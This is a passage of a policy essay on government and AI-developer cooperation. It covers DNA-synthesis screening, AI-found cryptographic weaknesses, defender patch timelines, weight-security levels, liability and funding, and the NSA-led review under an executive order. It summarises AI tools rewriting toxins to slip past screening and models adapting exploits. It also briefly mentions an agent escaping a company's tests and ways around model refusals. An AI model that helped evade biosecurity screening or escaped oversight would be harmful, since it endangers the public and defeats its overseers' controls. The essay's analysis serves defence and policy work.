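DNA-synthesis screening, a biological defence, is more like the repaired program. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone who has used a model to help with a dangerous organism or toxin may still need to buy DNA, and screening can stop the order whether the help came from Claude or from a model running on a home computer.

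AI can weaken this defence too. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used open-source protein-design software to rewrite known toxins and other dangerous proteins, without making any of them. Screening programs missed many of the rewritten versions. The researchers treated this like a software flaw, telling the screening companies privately, helping them write patches and publishing only after the patches were in use. The patched programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

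This is a good example of how a threat evaluation should end, and it was manageable because there were few screening programs. The remaining gap is that a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. By late November 2026 the United States had a national policy for nucleic acid screening, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. Before the announcement, both companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

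The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but a quick code fix would not remove them because they are in the underlying mathematics. The defence is to replace the affected cryptography with NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers and are unaffected by these findings. Both companies had expected their own switch to take several more years. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to switch critical systems sooner.

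Telling the government first avoided much of what went wrong with PHP. No video leaked, and defenders learned what to do without attackers learning how the attack works. But the announcement revealed that an attack exists, which is useful to a hostile state with good mathematicians and its own models. The companies probably had to accept that, because few organisations would replace working cryptography without a reason.

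Secrecy also makes the danger hard for outsiders to judge. A hospital cannot tell from the statement which of its systems rely on the weak algorithms, so it has to follow the government's general advice to switch all of them. The switch protects only future messages, so an adversary who has recorded encrypted traffic could still read it if the weakness affects the cryptography that protected it.

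### How much time defenders have

A rough calculation shows how these delays add up:

days left = open-weight lag − access delay − finding − fixing − installing

The open-weight lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found on December 3 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Attackers can choose the best open-weight model available, so 93 days is the natural starting point for estimating how much time defenders have.

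Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners receive it. Suppose the government uses all 30 days and the 93-day lag starts on the first day. Suppose defenders then need 12 days to find a flaw, as Calif did with PHP, and 14 days to fix it, Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. If users install the patch within 30 days, 7 days remain (93 − 30 − 12 − 14 − 30).

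| Assumptions | Lag | Access | Find | Fix | Install | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 93 | 30 | 12 | 14 | 30 | 7 |
| Fix as slow as PHP's | 93 | 30 | 12 | 71 | 30 | −50 |
| PHP's fix, instant discovery | 93 | 30 | 0 | 71 | 30 | −38 |
| PHP's fix, instant discovery, immediate access | 93 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 30 | −8 |
| PHP's fix, Ergo's lag | 177 | 30 | 12 | 71 | 30 | 34 |
| PHP's fix, nine-month lag, six months to install | 274 | 30 | 12 | 71 | 180 | −19 |
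| Quick fix, access eight weeks after launch | 93 | 56 | 12 | 14 | 30 | −19 |

If a repair takes 71 days, as PHP's did, defenders miss the deadline by 50 days. A model that found the flaw instantly would save only 12 of those days. If defenders also had access from the first day, they would still be 8 days late. Cutting the repair to 14 days would save 57 days, more than the 42 saved by instant discovery and immediate access together.

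The quick-fix row is also optimistic. Anthropic gave its two-week average when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, which were probably the easier ones. The 30 days for installation is optimistic too, since more than half of the exposed PHP servers still lacked the fix after 29 days.

Delays in access matter most when everything else goes quickly. The last row of the table uses the 56 days between Glasswing's launch and the June announcement of its second group of partners. Access can also stop without warning. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reported. The government relaxed the order weeks later.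 A two-week interruption would turn the 7-day margin in the quick-fix row into a 7-day delay.

The lag is the least certain number in the calculation. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported estimates of about four months from both Mozilla and Epoch AI. By November, Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggested the lag could reach nine months, as the United States restricts China's access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Governments should probably plan for the shorter lag, because overestimating the time available is more dangerous than underestimating it.

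General benchmarks may also be a poor guide to hacking ability. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP exploit and asked them to adapt it to a realistic, isolated copy of a website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM 5.3 failed to break into the remote target after more than 20 hours, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the first step. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, so the lag for this skill was probably longer than 93 days.

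Open models seem much closer to frontier models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini had eight models search one web application for 15 flaws that its maintainers had already fixed. The open-weight models narrowly trailed the best frontier models. Both results come from Hacktron staff testing a single target, so they are weak evidence of how far open models lag in general. If the pattern holds, attackers with open models will be able to find many flaws for some time before they can reliably exploit the harder ones.

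Cost also slows some attackers. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's most expensive chips. That rules out most people with a home computer, but it would not stop a state or a criminal group with enough money to rent the machines.

Some attackers, such as a hostile state with its own secret model, face no lag. The calculation also assumes a single deadline for fixing a flaw and installing the patch, but publishing the patch starts a second, shorter one. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and with PHP they were scanning for targets within hours. Anyone who had not installed the patch was then in more danger than before its release, even though no open-weight model had caught up.

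The cryptographic weaknesses leave even less time. From December 5 to the end of June 2027 is 207 days, which is longer than either of Raschka's lags, and that is the schedule of two rich companies that knew about the problem early. Most other organisations will take longer. They have some extra time because the models that made the discoveries were unreleased, so they were ahead of the frontier that Raschka measures. Secrecy about the methods may add more, but outsiders can't tell how much.

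Defenders can take some precautions without waiting for a patch. Anthropic recommends older ones such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default network settings and keeping good logs. Several of the confirmed PHP break-ins involved firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and their owners could have blocked that access at any time. These measures make a disaster less likely if a deadline is missed, though they don't remove the flaw.

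### Small organisations

Giving a few large companies early access seems unfair to everyone else. A rural hospital runs some of the same software as a big bank, but the bank may have months to prepare for a flaw that the hospital learns about only when attackers do. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

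Releasing the model to everyone at once would not solve this, because attackers would get it the same day, reducing the lag to zero. Small organisations also write little of the software they depend on, so most of the protection they can get from early access comes through the companies and volunteers who maintain it. For example, when Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a village clinic gets the same fix as JPMorganChase.

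The PHP case shows that this can work very well. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the hosting company patched more than 6 million websites without its customers having to do anything. OVHcloud also wrote its own fixes for eight old versions that had no official one, and its firewall was monitoring for attacks before the patches came out. A shop with a website on this service was probably safer than a much larger organisation running its own old server.

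But early access leaves some small organisations worse off, whichever partners get it first. A faster search for flaws produces more patches, and attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Organisations that install updates promptly benefit, but those that install them months later, or run unsupported software, may be easier to attack than if nobody had searched.

People with early access can also put outsiders at risk by talking too soon. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticises security companies and researchers who raced to be first with news of the PHP flaws, and argues that this left customers without early access facing "hours of exposure". Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but the timeline supports its complaint. A partner that breaks an agreed release time should lose its early access.

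The opposite problem arises when a partner finds a flaw that affects others and keeps quiet. Anthropic's first agreements with Glasswing partners were confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that in May Anthropic allowed them to publish what they found. Publication lets organisations without the model look for the same flaws in their own systems.

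Executive Order 14409 also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how the government will fund the expanded services for states and local authorities. Access to a model would do little for a hospital with one overworked technician, who could not repair a supplier's software even with a perfect description of the flaw. Paying a company to host the hospital's systems, install updates and replace unsupported machines would protect it much better.

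## What do companies need in return, and who pays?

Working with governments on security is expensive for frontier developers. It takes engineers away from products, and its training runs use chips that the companies need for their next models. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, setting aside 1% of its computing and infrastructure for this work would cost about $33 million a month, more than twice CAISI's annual working budget.

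The work also puts company secrets at risk. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies that join the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 may get closer help with security but also face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. Federal computer systems would then hold their answers, so spies could try to steal the information from the government as well as from the companies.

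Companies benefit when governments test their products. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, for example, let OpenAI fix a serious flaw. Companies get no such benefit from studying a model that a hostile state might build, because the findings don't improve anything they sell. The case for offering companies something in return is therefore strongest for the work furthest from their products.

### What governments have delivered since 2024

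Companies don't all want the same things. When the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to help AI laboratories improve their security, while Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Zelikow and colleagues had listed more needs a few months earlier, and the federal government has met some of them.

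| What companies need | Delivered since 2024 | Not delivered, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Agreements with eight companies to run models on classified Pentagon networks | Long-term contracts for threat evaluation |
| Threat intelligence | The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, for software flaws | Regular briefings on who is targeting developers |
| Clearances and visas | Agreements that allow classified testing | An easier route for foreign researchers |
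| Protection of weights | An order to agencies to help, and RAND's designs | A working data centre at the highest security level |
| Defence of data centres | The same order | A plan for who would defend them in an attack |
| Power and permits | Faster federal permits and some federal land | A permitting law from Congress |
| Government data | The nuclear agency's list of warning signs, and secret chemistry questions for testing | Wider access to classified or police data |
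| Legal cover for sharing information | Short extensions of a 2015 law | A long renewal, and an exemption from antitrust law |
| Safe harbours | Voluntary guidance | A federal limit on liability |

The federal government has done more on power and permits than on companies' other needs. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites to host some. Congress still had a permitting bill on its agenda for the end of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Zelikow and colleagues had proposed removing obstacles only for a few urgent projects connected with allied defence. The 2025 order helps large data centres whether or not their owners do any security work, so the government gave away help it could have offered in exchange for that work.

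Immigration policy has become less favorable to companies that rely on foreign researchers. In September 2025 the president put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The June 2026 order to keep foreign nationals off Anthropic's newest models was similarly unwelcoming to foreign researchers whose help the government needs.

### The RAND security levels

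Stopping a foreign state from stealing its models is the hardest thing for a company to do alone. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels according to the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
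| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND describes a Level 5 attack as the work of up to 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, assumes that such attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public. A company cannot easily defend itself against methods it has never heard of. The people most likely to know these methods work for agencies such as the National Security Agency. This is a large part of why RAND thinks companies need government help to reach Level 5 security.

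Model weights are also harder to protect than a secret file that a government can lock in a vault, because the developer has to keep them running on thousands of chips that serve the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that even creating the option of protecting some weights against states could take years. It suggests that the intelligence agencies and CAISI start exploring how to do it together.

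Some of the necessary technology is also immature. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared 126 measures from Levels 2 to 4 with existing security standards and found several that no standard covered in detail. One is limiting how fast data can leave a system, which would make copying a huge file of weights very slow. Another is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data isolated even while working on it. Chipmakers already sell this, but in 2025 nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. The report recommends that governments pay for prototypes and large trials.

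Mitch and colleagues suggest that the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) send teams to test developers' networks by attacking them, then show the developers the weak points. They also propose letting developers use federal programmes for vetting staff, as transport companies do.

Even a company that could afford Level 5 might not want to pay for it. If its model were stolen, the company would lose some sales, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack that used the model. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up had all concluded that the market would not provide enough protection by itself.

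Level 5 may be worth the trouble even though open-weight models catch up within months. A developer might spend years building defences that protect each model for only three to nine months, but defenders have those months to repair their software, and a theft would leave them no time to prepare against the thief. The argument is even stronger for unreleased models like those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. For an older model that anyone can nearly match, Level 3 is probably enough.

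Protecting the weights still leaves a company's know-how exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain a developer's research ideas. Some of these ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Locked-down data centres do little to prevent such leaks, but staff vetting and counterintelligence help more, and governments have long experience of both.

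### Sharing threat intelligence

Companies already receive warnings from the government, but the people Mitch and colleagues interviewed were often dissatisfied with them. Some of the information was irrelevant or gave them nothing to act on, and they had to deal with too many agencies. One complained that the government focused on technical details, such as signs of a particular intrusion, that companies can often get themselves. It would be more useful to hear that a particular state had made stealing the company's model weights a priority, because that would help the board decide how much to spend on security.

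Much of that intelligence is secret. The government can give some of a developer's staff security clearances, but they need access to specially protected rooms to read the material and may be unable to tell their colleagues about it. The alternative is a "tearline", a declassified summary that gives the warning but leaves out how the agency got it. Tearlines reach more people and probably suit most warnings, but clearances are worth the trouble for the few engineers who design a company's defences against states.

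CSET points out that agencies can share a lot without revealing any intelligence. They have run secure buildings and networks for decades, and a developer could copy their practices without knowing which spies those practices are meant to stop. Companies can offer information in return, because they see how attackers use their models. CSET suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could pass information between its members and national security agencies.

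Sharing more information does not always help. Mitch and colleagues warn that too many reports can hide an important one, and that companies have ignored several of the government's earlier sharing platforms. They recommend that the government first ask developers what they need, then name one agency as their main contact. That would cost very little. The June 2026 memorandum ordered partnerships with industry that could include sharing information, but their results are not public.

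### The law on sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against one, with Gold Eagle. The law was to expire in September 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, the latest of which ends on December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

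The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law until 2035 and add definitions for AI. A vote to open debate on the Senate's version failed in July, and debate had still not begun by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, says a long renewal must include a provision on speech. A company planning a joint programme with the government therefore cannot count on legal protection beyond next week, even though neither dispute has much to do with AI.

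The existing law clearly helps a company that wants to report an intrusion, but it may not cover a new way to get around a model's refusals or a test showing that a model can help make a toxin. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to explicitly include AI-specific vulnerabilities in the law.

Companies that share information with each other also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in June (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a nearly identical one in July (Congressional Record, 2026). Both would let companies share information about serious AI dangers or help each other address them, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control and theft by hostile states. Companies could also agree to delay or limit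 a model if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were worried about. Latta's version would require them to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) too.

The conditions are fairly strict. Almost everything the companies exchange must serve security, and anyone receiving it must have controls to stop other uses. If somebody sues, the company must prove it qualifies. Exchanging prices or dividing up a market would remain illegal, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an abuse.

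Companies may not need an exemption for ordinary sharing. In September 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep out new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks the law already permits genuine work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its talks with the two companies. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiver.

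They may be thinking of different kinds of cooperation. In 2014, the two antitrust agencies told companies that sharing technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. An agreement to release models later is much riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. A new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology down, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing laws would give such agreements only partial protection.

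Threat evaluation mostly needs the first kind of sharing. If an agent escapes from one company's tests, that company can warn the others without sharing prices or delaying a product. The antitrust agencies could probably reassure the companies' lawyers by updating their guidance, which would not require Congress to act. But the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

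### Safe harbours

A company that releases a model also risks being sued by victims of the model's misuse. Courts then have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, which is hard when a new technology has no agreed standard. Zelikow and colleagues expect courts and standards bodies to rely on the public institutes' voluntary guidance before that guidance supports explicit safe harbours. CSET agrees that government work on best practices could clarify the legal duty.

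American liability law belongs mostly to the states, so the essay favors guidance that courts can choose to follow over a federal law that replaces state rules. CAISI has published some such guidance, including the October practices for control incidents, but following it does not guarantee a company protection. According to Tam's *United States*, several bills in Congress would impose duties on frontier developers, but none had become law by November. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027.

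Government testing can also increase a company's legal risk. Zelikow and colleagues write that if an institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its benefits, its maker could face liability large enough to bankrupt the company. This may give companies a reason to behave well, as they argue, but it could also lead a cautious lawyer to advise against testing, since a company that never ordered a test would have no damaging report on file.

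A good safe harbour would remove that incentive. It would protect a company that gave testers proper access, fixed what they found within an agreed time and reported incidents honestly, but not one that hid a result. Google asked for something much broader in March 2025, when it said developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". A company with that protection would have less reason to let anyone test its models, because it would be safe from lawsuits over misuse whatever the tests found.

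### Direct and indirect money

Zelikow and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect money. Direct money is what a government pays a company for a service, such as running tests or training a model on classified data. Indirect money comes from investors and customers. Governments have an interest in it because the partnership works only while companies can afford to stay at the frontier.

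A government contract worth $1 billion a year would equal a little over 0.1% of the $828 billion that five American companies may invest in 2026. It could pay for a very good team of engineers, but it could not keep a company at the frontier if investors left. A government needs several capable partners, though, so it has no particular interest in any one company's profits.

Even the direct payments are hard to arrange, because Congress provides most funding one year at a time. A company that agrees to build a secure facility or hire 50 engineers with clearances takes on costs for many years, and Congress may not fund the work the following year. The essay therefore recommends longer contracts that depend less on annual budgets.

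In October 2026, for example, the financial year began without a full budget, and temporary funding runs out on December 11. By late October the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate had not completed floor action on any of them. Agencies on temporary funding usually cannot start new programmes, so even an official with an approved plan and a willing company may have to wait.

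Executive Order 14409 gave agencies a long list of new tasks, most due within 30 or 60 days, but no new money. One task was to find existing grants that could pay for research on using AI to detect software flaws. Any new funds would have to come from Congress, because a president cannot appropriate money by executive order.

Companies sometimes contribute instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they offered credits to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Credits are useful, but they cost companies less than their face value, and a laboratory cannot pay staff with them.

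### How Project BioShield buys what nobody else will

The United States has previously bought defences that had no commercial market. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the government wanted vaccines and drugs against anthrax, smallpox and other possible weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2006) explains that companies had little reason to spend millions of dollars developing these products because the diseases were rare.

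Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield and a reserve of $5.6 billion to last ten years. The government could promise to buy a product that still needed up to eight years of development, and would normally pay on delivery. This gave companies a customer without requiring taxpayers to pay for a vaccine that never arrived.

The first large contract showed the weakness of that design. In 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to pay for the development itself, ran into problems with the vaccine's stability and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006. It had lost little money, but after two years it still had no new vaccine.

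That same month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support products through the expensive middle stages of development and to manage BioShield's purchases. It also allowed the government to pay up to half of a contract before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* reports that some people involved still doubted the changes were enough.

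The programme did deliver products. BARDA's *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs*, a page archived in 2009, lists nine contracts since 2004 and 17 products in the stockpile, covering six threats. That is a respectable result for products with almost no other buyers, although the count does not measure how well they would work in an attack.

The reserve was not fully secure. Later Congresses cancelled or moved $2.291 billion of it, about 41%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Much of that money still went to related work, including pandemic influenza and earlier stages of drug development. When the ten years ended, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, according to ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. This kept the average at $560 million a year, but the new sum was only permission to spend. Congress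 had to provide the money each year, and for 2014 it provided $255 million, less than half the average.

A similar fund for AI defences would not be prohibitively expensive. Paying for 1% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for a year would cost the government about $400 million at current rates, less than BioShield's yearly average. Congress should provide several years of funding upfront, as it did in 2004, and make the money harder to take back.

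What the fund paid for would matter more than its size. BioShield could count doses. In cybersecurity, the fund should pay for tested patches, and pay more once most users have installed them, because paying for each flaw discovered would make the backlog of unfixed ones worse. For misuse filters, the government would have to buy continuing maintenance, since a filter may need changes every month, while a vaccine can sit in a warehouse for years.

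Paying on delivery would also work badly for threat evaluation. A careful team may spend six months finding that an adversary's model would be harmless, which is a valuable result. If alarming findings paid more, the team would have an incentive to produce them. A fixed fee for staff and computing time avoids this problem, as long as someone outside the company checks the quality of the work.

### Is this a subsidy for rich companies?

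Many people will object to paying any of this, because frontier developers create much of the danger and can afford to deal with it. A chemical company does not expect the taxpayer to pay for its safety tests. On this view, a government that pays AI companies to be careful rewards them for past negligence and may teach them to take no precautions unless they are paid.

The objection holds for product safety evaluation. A company that sells a model should pay to test it, maintain its filters and fix its own software. The larger American developers were already letting CAISI and UK AISI test many of their models without a government purchasing program like BioShield, so paying for that testing would mostly fund work that would have happened anyway.

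The case for making companies pay is much weaker for threats they did not create. If officials want to know what a hostile army could do with a model trained on its own sensor data, the work protects the whole country and gives the developer nothing to sell. Governments pay defence contractors for such work, and AI companies have no special duty to do it for free. The government should pay the actual cost plus a modest profit, and should own the results.

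American nuclear power plants suggest one way for companies and the government to divide the cost of weight security. Plant operators pay for guards and barriers against saboteurs, but federal rules do not require them to defend against an attack by a foreign enemy. By analogy, an AI developer would pay for Level 3, since criminals and dishonest employees are normal business risks, and the government would share the extra cost of Levels 4 and 5. This split is generous to AI companies, because a stolen model can do harm anywhere in the world. A government that shares the cost should therefore get something specific in return, such as the right to inspect the defences and to test the company's strongest models before release.

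Money alone may not buy that access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release, and a fee of a few million pounds is unlikely to have changed that decision. Faster permits, a secure site or protection from lawsuits would probably be worth more to a company of that size, and governments can make each of them conditional on cooperation.

The public money doesn't all have to go to frontier developers. Paying for a few more maintainers at the PHP Foundation might have shortened the 71 days the October fix took, without subsidising a rich AI company.

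## Which institution should run the evaluations?

Some organisation has to receive the companies' models, test them and tell the government what the models can do. Zelikow and colleagues call this organisation the intermediary and say it could be one institution or several. The four main candidates are a civilian institute, an intelligence agency, a federally funded research centre and a private auditor.

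### What the intermediary has to do

An intermediary has to keep developers' unreleased models and the details of their safeguards secret, along with what intelligence agencies tell it about weapons and hostile states. It also needs staff who understand frontier models well enough to notice when a test has gone wrong, and most of those people could earn far more at a developer.

Zelikow and colleagues think the intermediary should not regulate the industry and should keep national regulators at arm's length. A company's engineers will probably tell a tester about an unfixed weakness if they expect help with it, but they will say much less if every admission goes into a regulator's file.

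But the essay also proposes that the intermediary give regulators relevant information, which conflicts with staying separate from them. American aviation partly solves this problem by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before passing the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration. That would work less well for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could often guess which one a report was about. Before testing, an AI intermediary would need to agree with developers on what it will tell regulators. For example, it could report dangerous capabilities and any serious weakness the company has left unfixed, but keep the model's architecture and the testers' notes confidential.

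| Design | Keeping secrets | Hiring | Distance from regulators | Informing regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian institute | Good for company secrets, but needs other agencies' help with classified work | Hard on government pay | Fair, though its parent department may also regulate | Easy |
| Intelligence agency | Very good for state secrets, but companies may worry about how it uses theirs | Good in cyber, weaker in other fields | Good on paper | Hard, because most results are classified |
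| Federally funded research centre | Good for both | Easier than in the civil service | Good | Through the agency that funds it |
| Private auditor | Good for company secrets, with little access to the state's | Easiest | Very good | Only if a contract or law requires it |

### A civilian institute

CAISI and UK AISI are both part of civilian departments. Zelikow and colleagues think civilian leadership may help sustain political support among allies, and warn that American security rules, such as those on arms exports, tend to obstruct multinational work. A civilian institute can also publish much of what it learns, so companies and courts can use its guidance.

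UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that this design can work. CAISI is looking for ways to limit what each side has to reveal. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work well enough, the government could test a company's model with secret questions without the company seeing the questions or the government seeing the weights.

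Hiring is harder, and the government struggles with it well beyond CAISI. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber specialists, had hired only ten people by late May. Executive Order 14409 required officials to expand the programme within 60 days.

CAISI is also closer to regulators than it looks, because its parent, the Commerce Department, houses the bureau that administers most controls on exports of commercial technology. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the June order that led Anthropic to cut off its newest models for 19 days as an export control. Whether or not CAISI's testing played any part in that order, a developer's lawyers will notice that the testers and the export regulators answer to the same secretary. Britain has a milder version of this problem, since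 UK AISI is in the department responsible for AI policy.

CAISI's greatest weakness is that the White House can easily sideline it, as its changes of director and withheld assessments have shown. Executive Order 14409 does not name CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

### The National Security Agency and Executive Order 14409

The order gives the most important decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out the following process:

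1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They consult NIST and several White House officials.
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is still developing passes the classified threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
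4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the use of the model apply.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

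The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often describe it. The public would wait longer, because the trusted-partner stage comes first and the order sets no length for it. An earlier plan had given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. Whether such a scheme should be compulsory for companies is a separate question from who should run it.

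There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows how the most capable states attack networks, so it can test for methods that a civilian tester may not know. Keeping the benchmark secret also stops developers from training their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

The NSA's experience is much less useful outside cyber. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone make a biological virus would not count as a covered frontier model. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration's approach as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety. Biological misuse is a national security issue, so the order leaves a large gap even within that focus.

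The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so early access to a model that excels at hacking may tempt it to keep some of the software flaws it finds for its own operations. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses the models. Those conditions could rule this out, but the administration has not published them. Foreign researchers at an American developer and foreign governments that buy its products have good reason to want to see them.

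Secrecy also makes it hard for the NSA to tell anyone else what it finds. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but makes no provision for sharing them with regulators. California's officials, who enforce one of the few American laws on frontier developers, would usually need clearances to read the results. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials apply public criteria and leave records that courts or outside experts can eventually review.

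### The August framework and the choice of trusted partners

On August 3 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework required by section 3 was finished. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios reporting. But those companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the White House briefed them the next day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

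Little else is public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure offensive cyber capability. Semafor expected them to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House planned to share the criteria for designating models only with the developers and researchers who need them. An official said the White House would not necessarily publish information just because it was unclassified, so at least some of the secrecy seems to be a choice.

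*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model by September, and that companies did not have to disclose their results or whether they were taking part. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could cut UK AISI off from early testing.

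A developer needs some idea of the threshold for government review to plan a release. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. She points out that the government has long published technical thresholds in export-control rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

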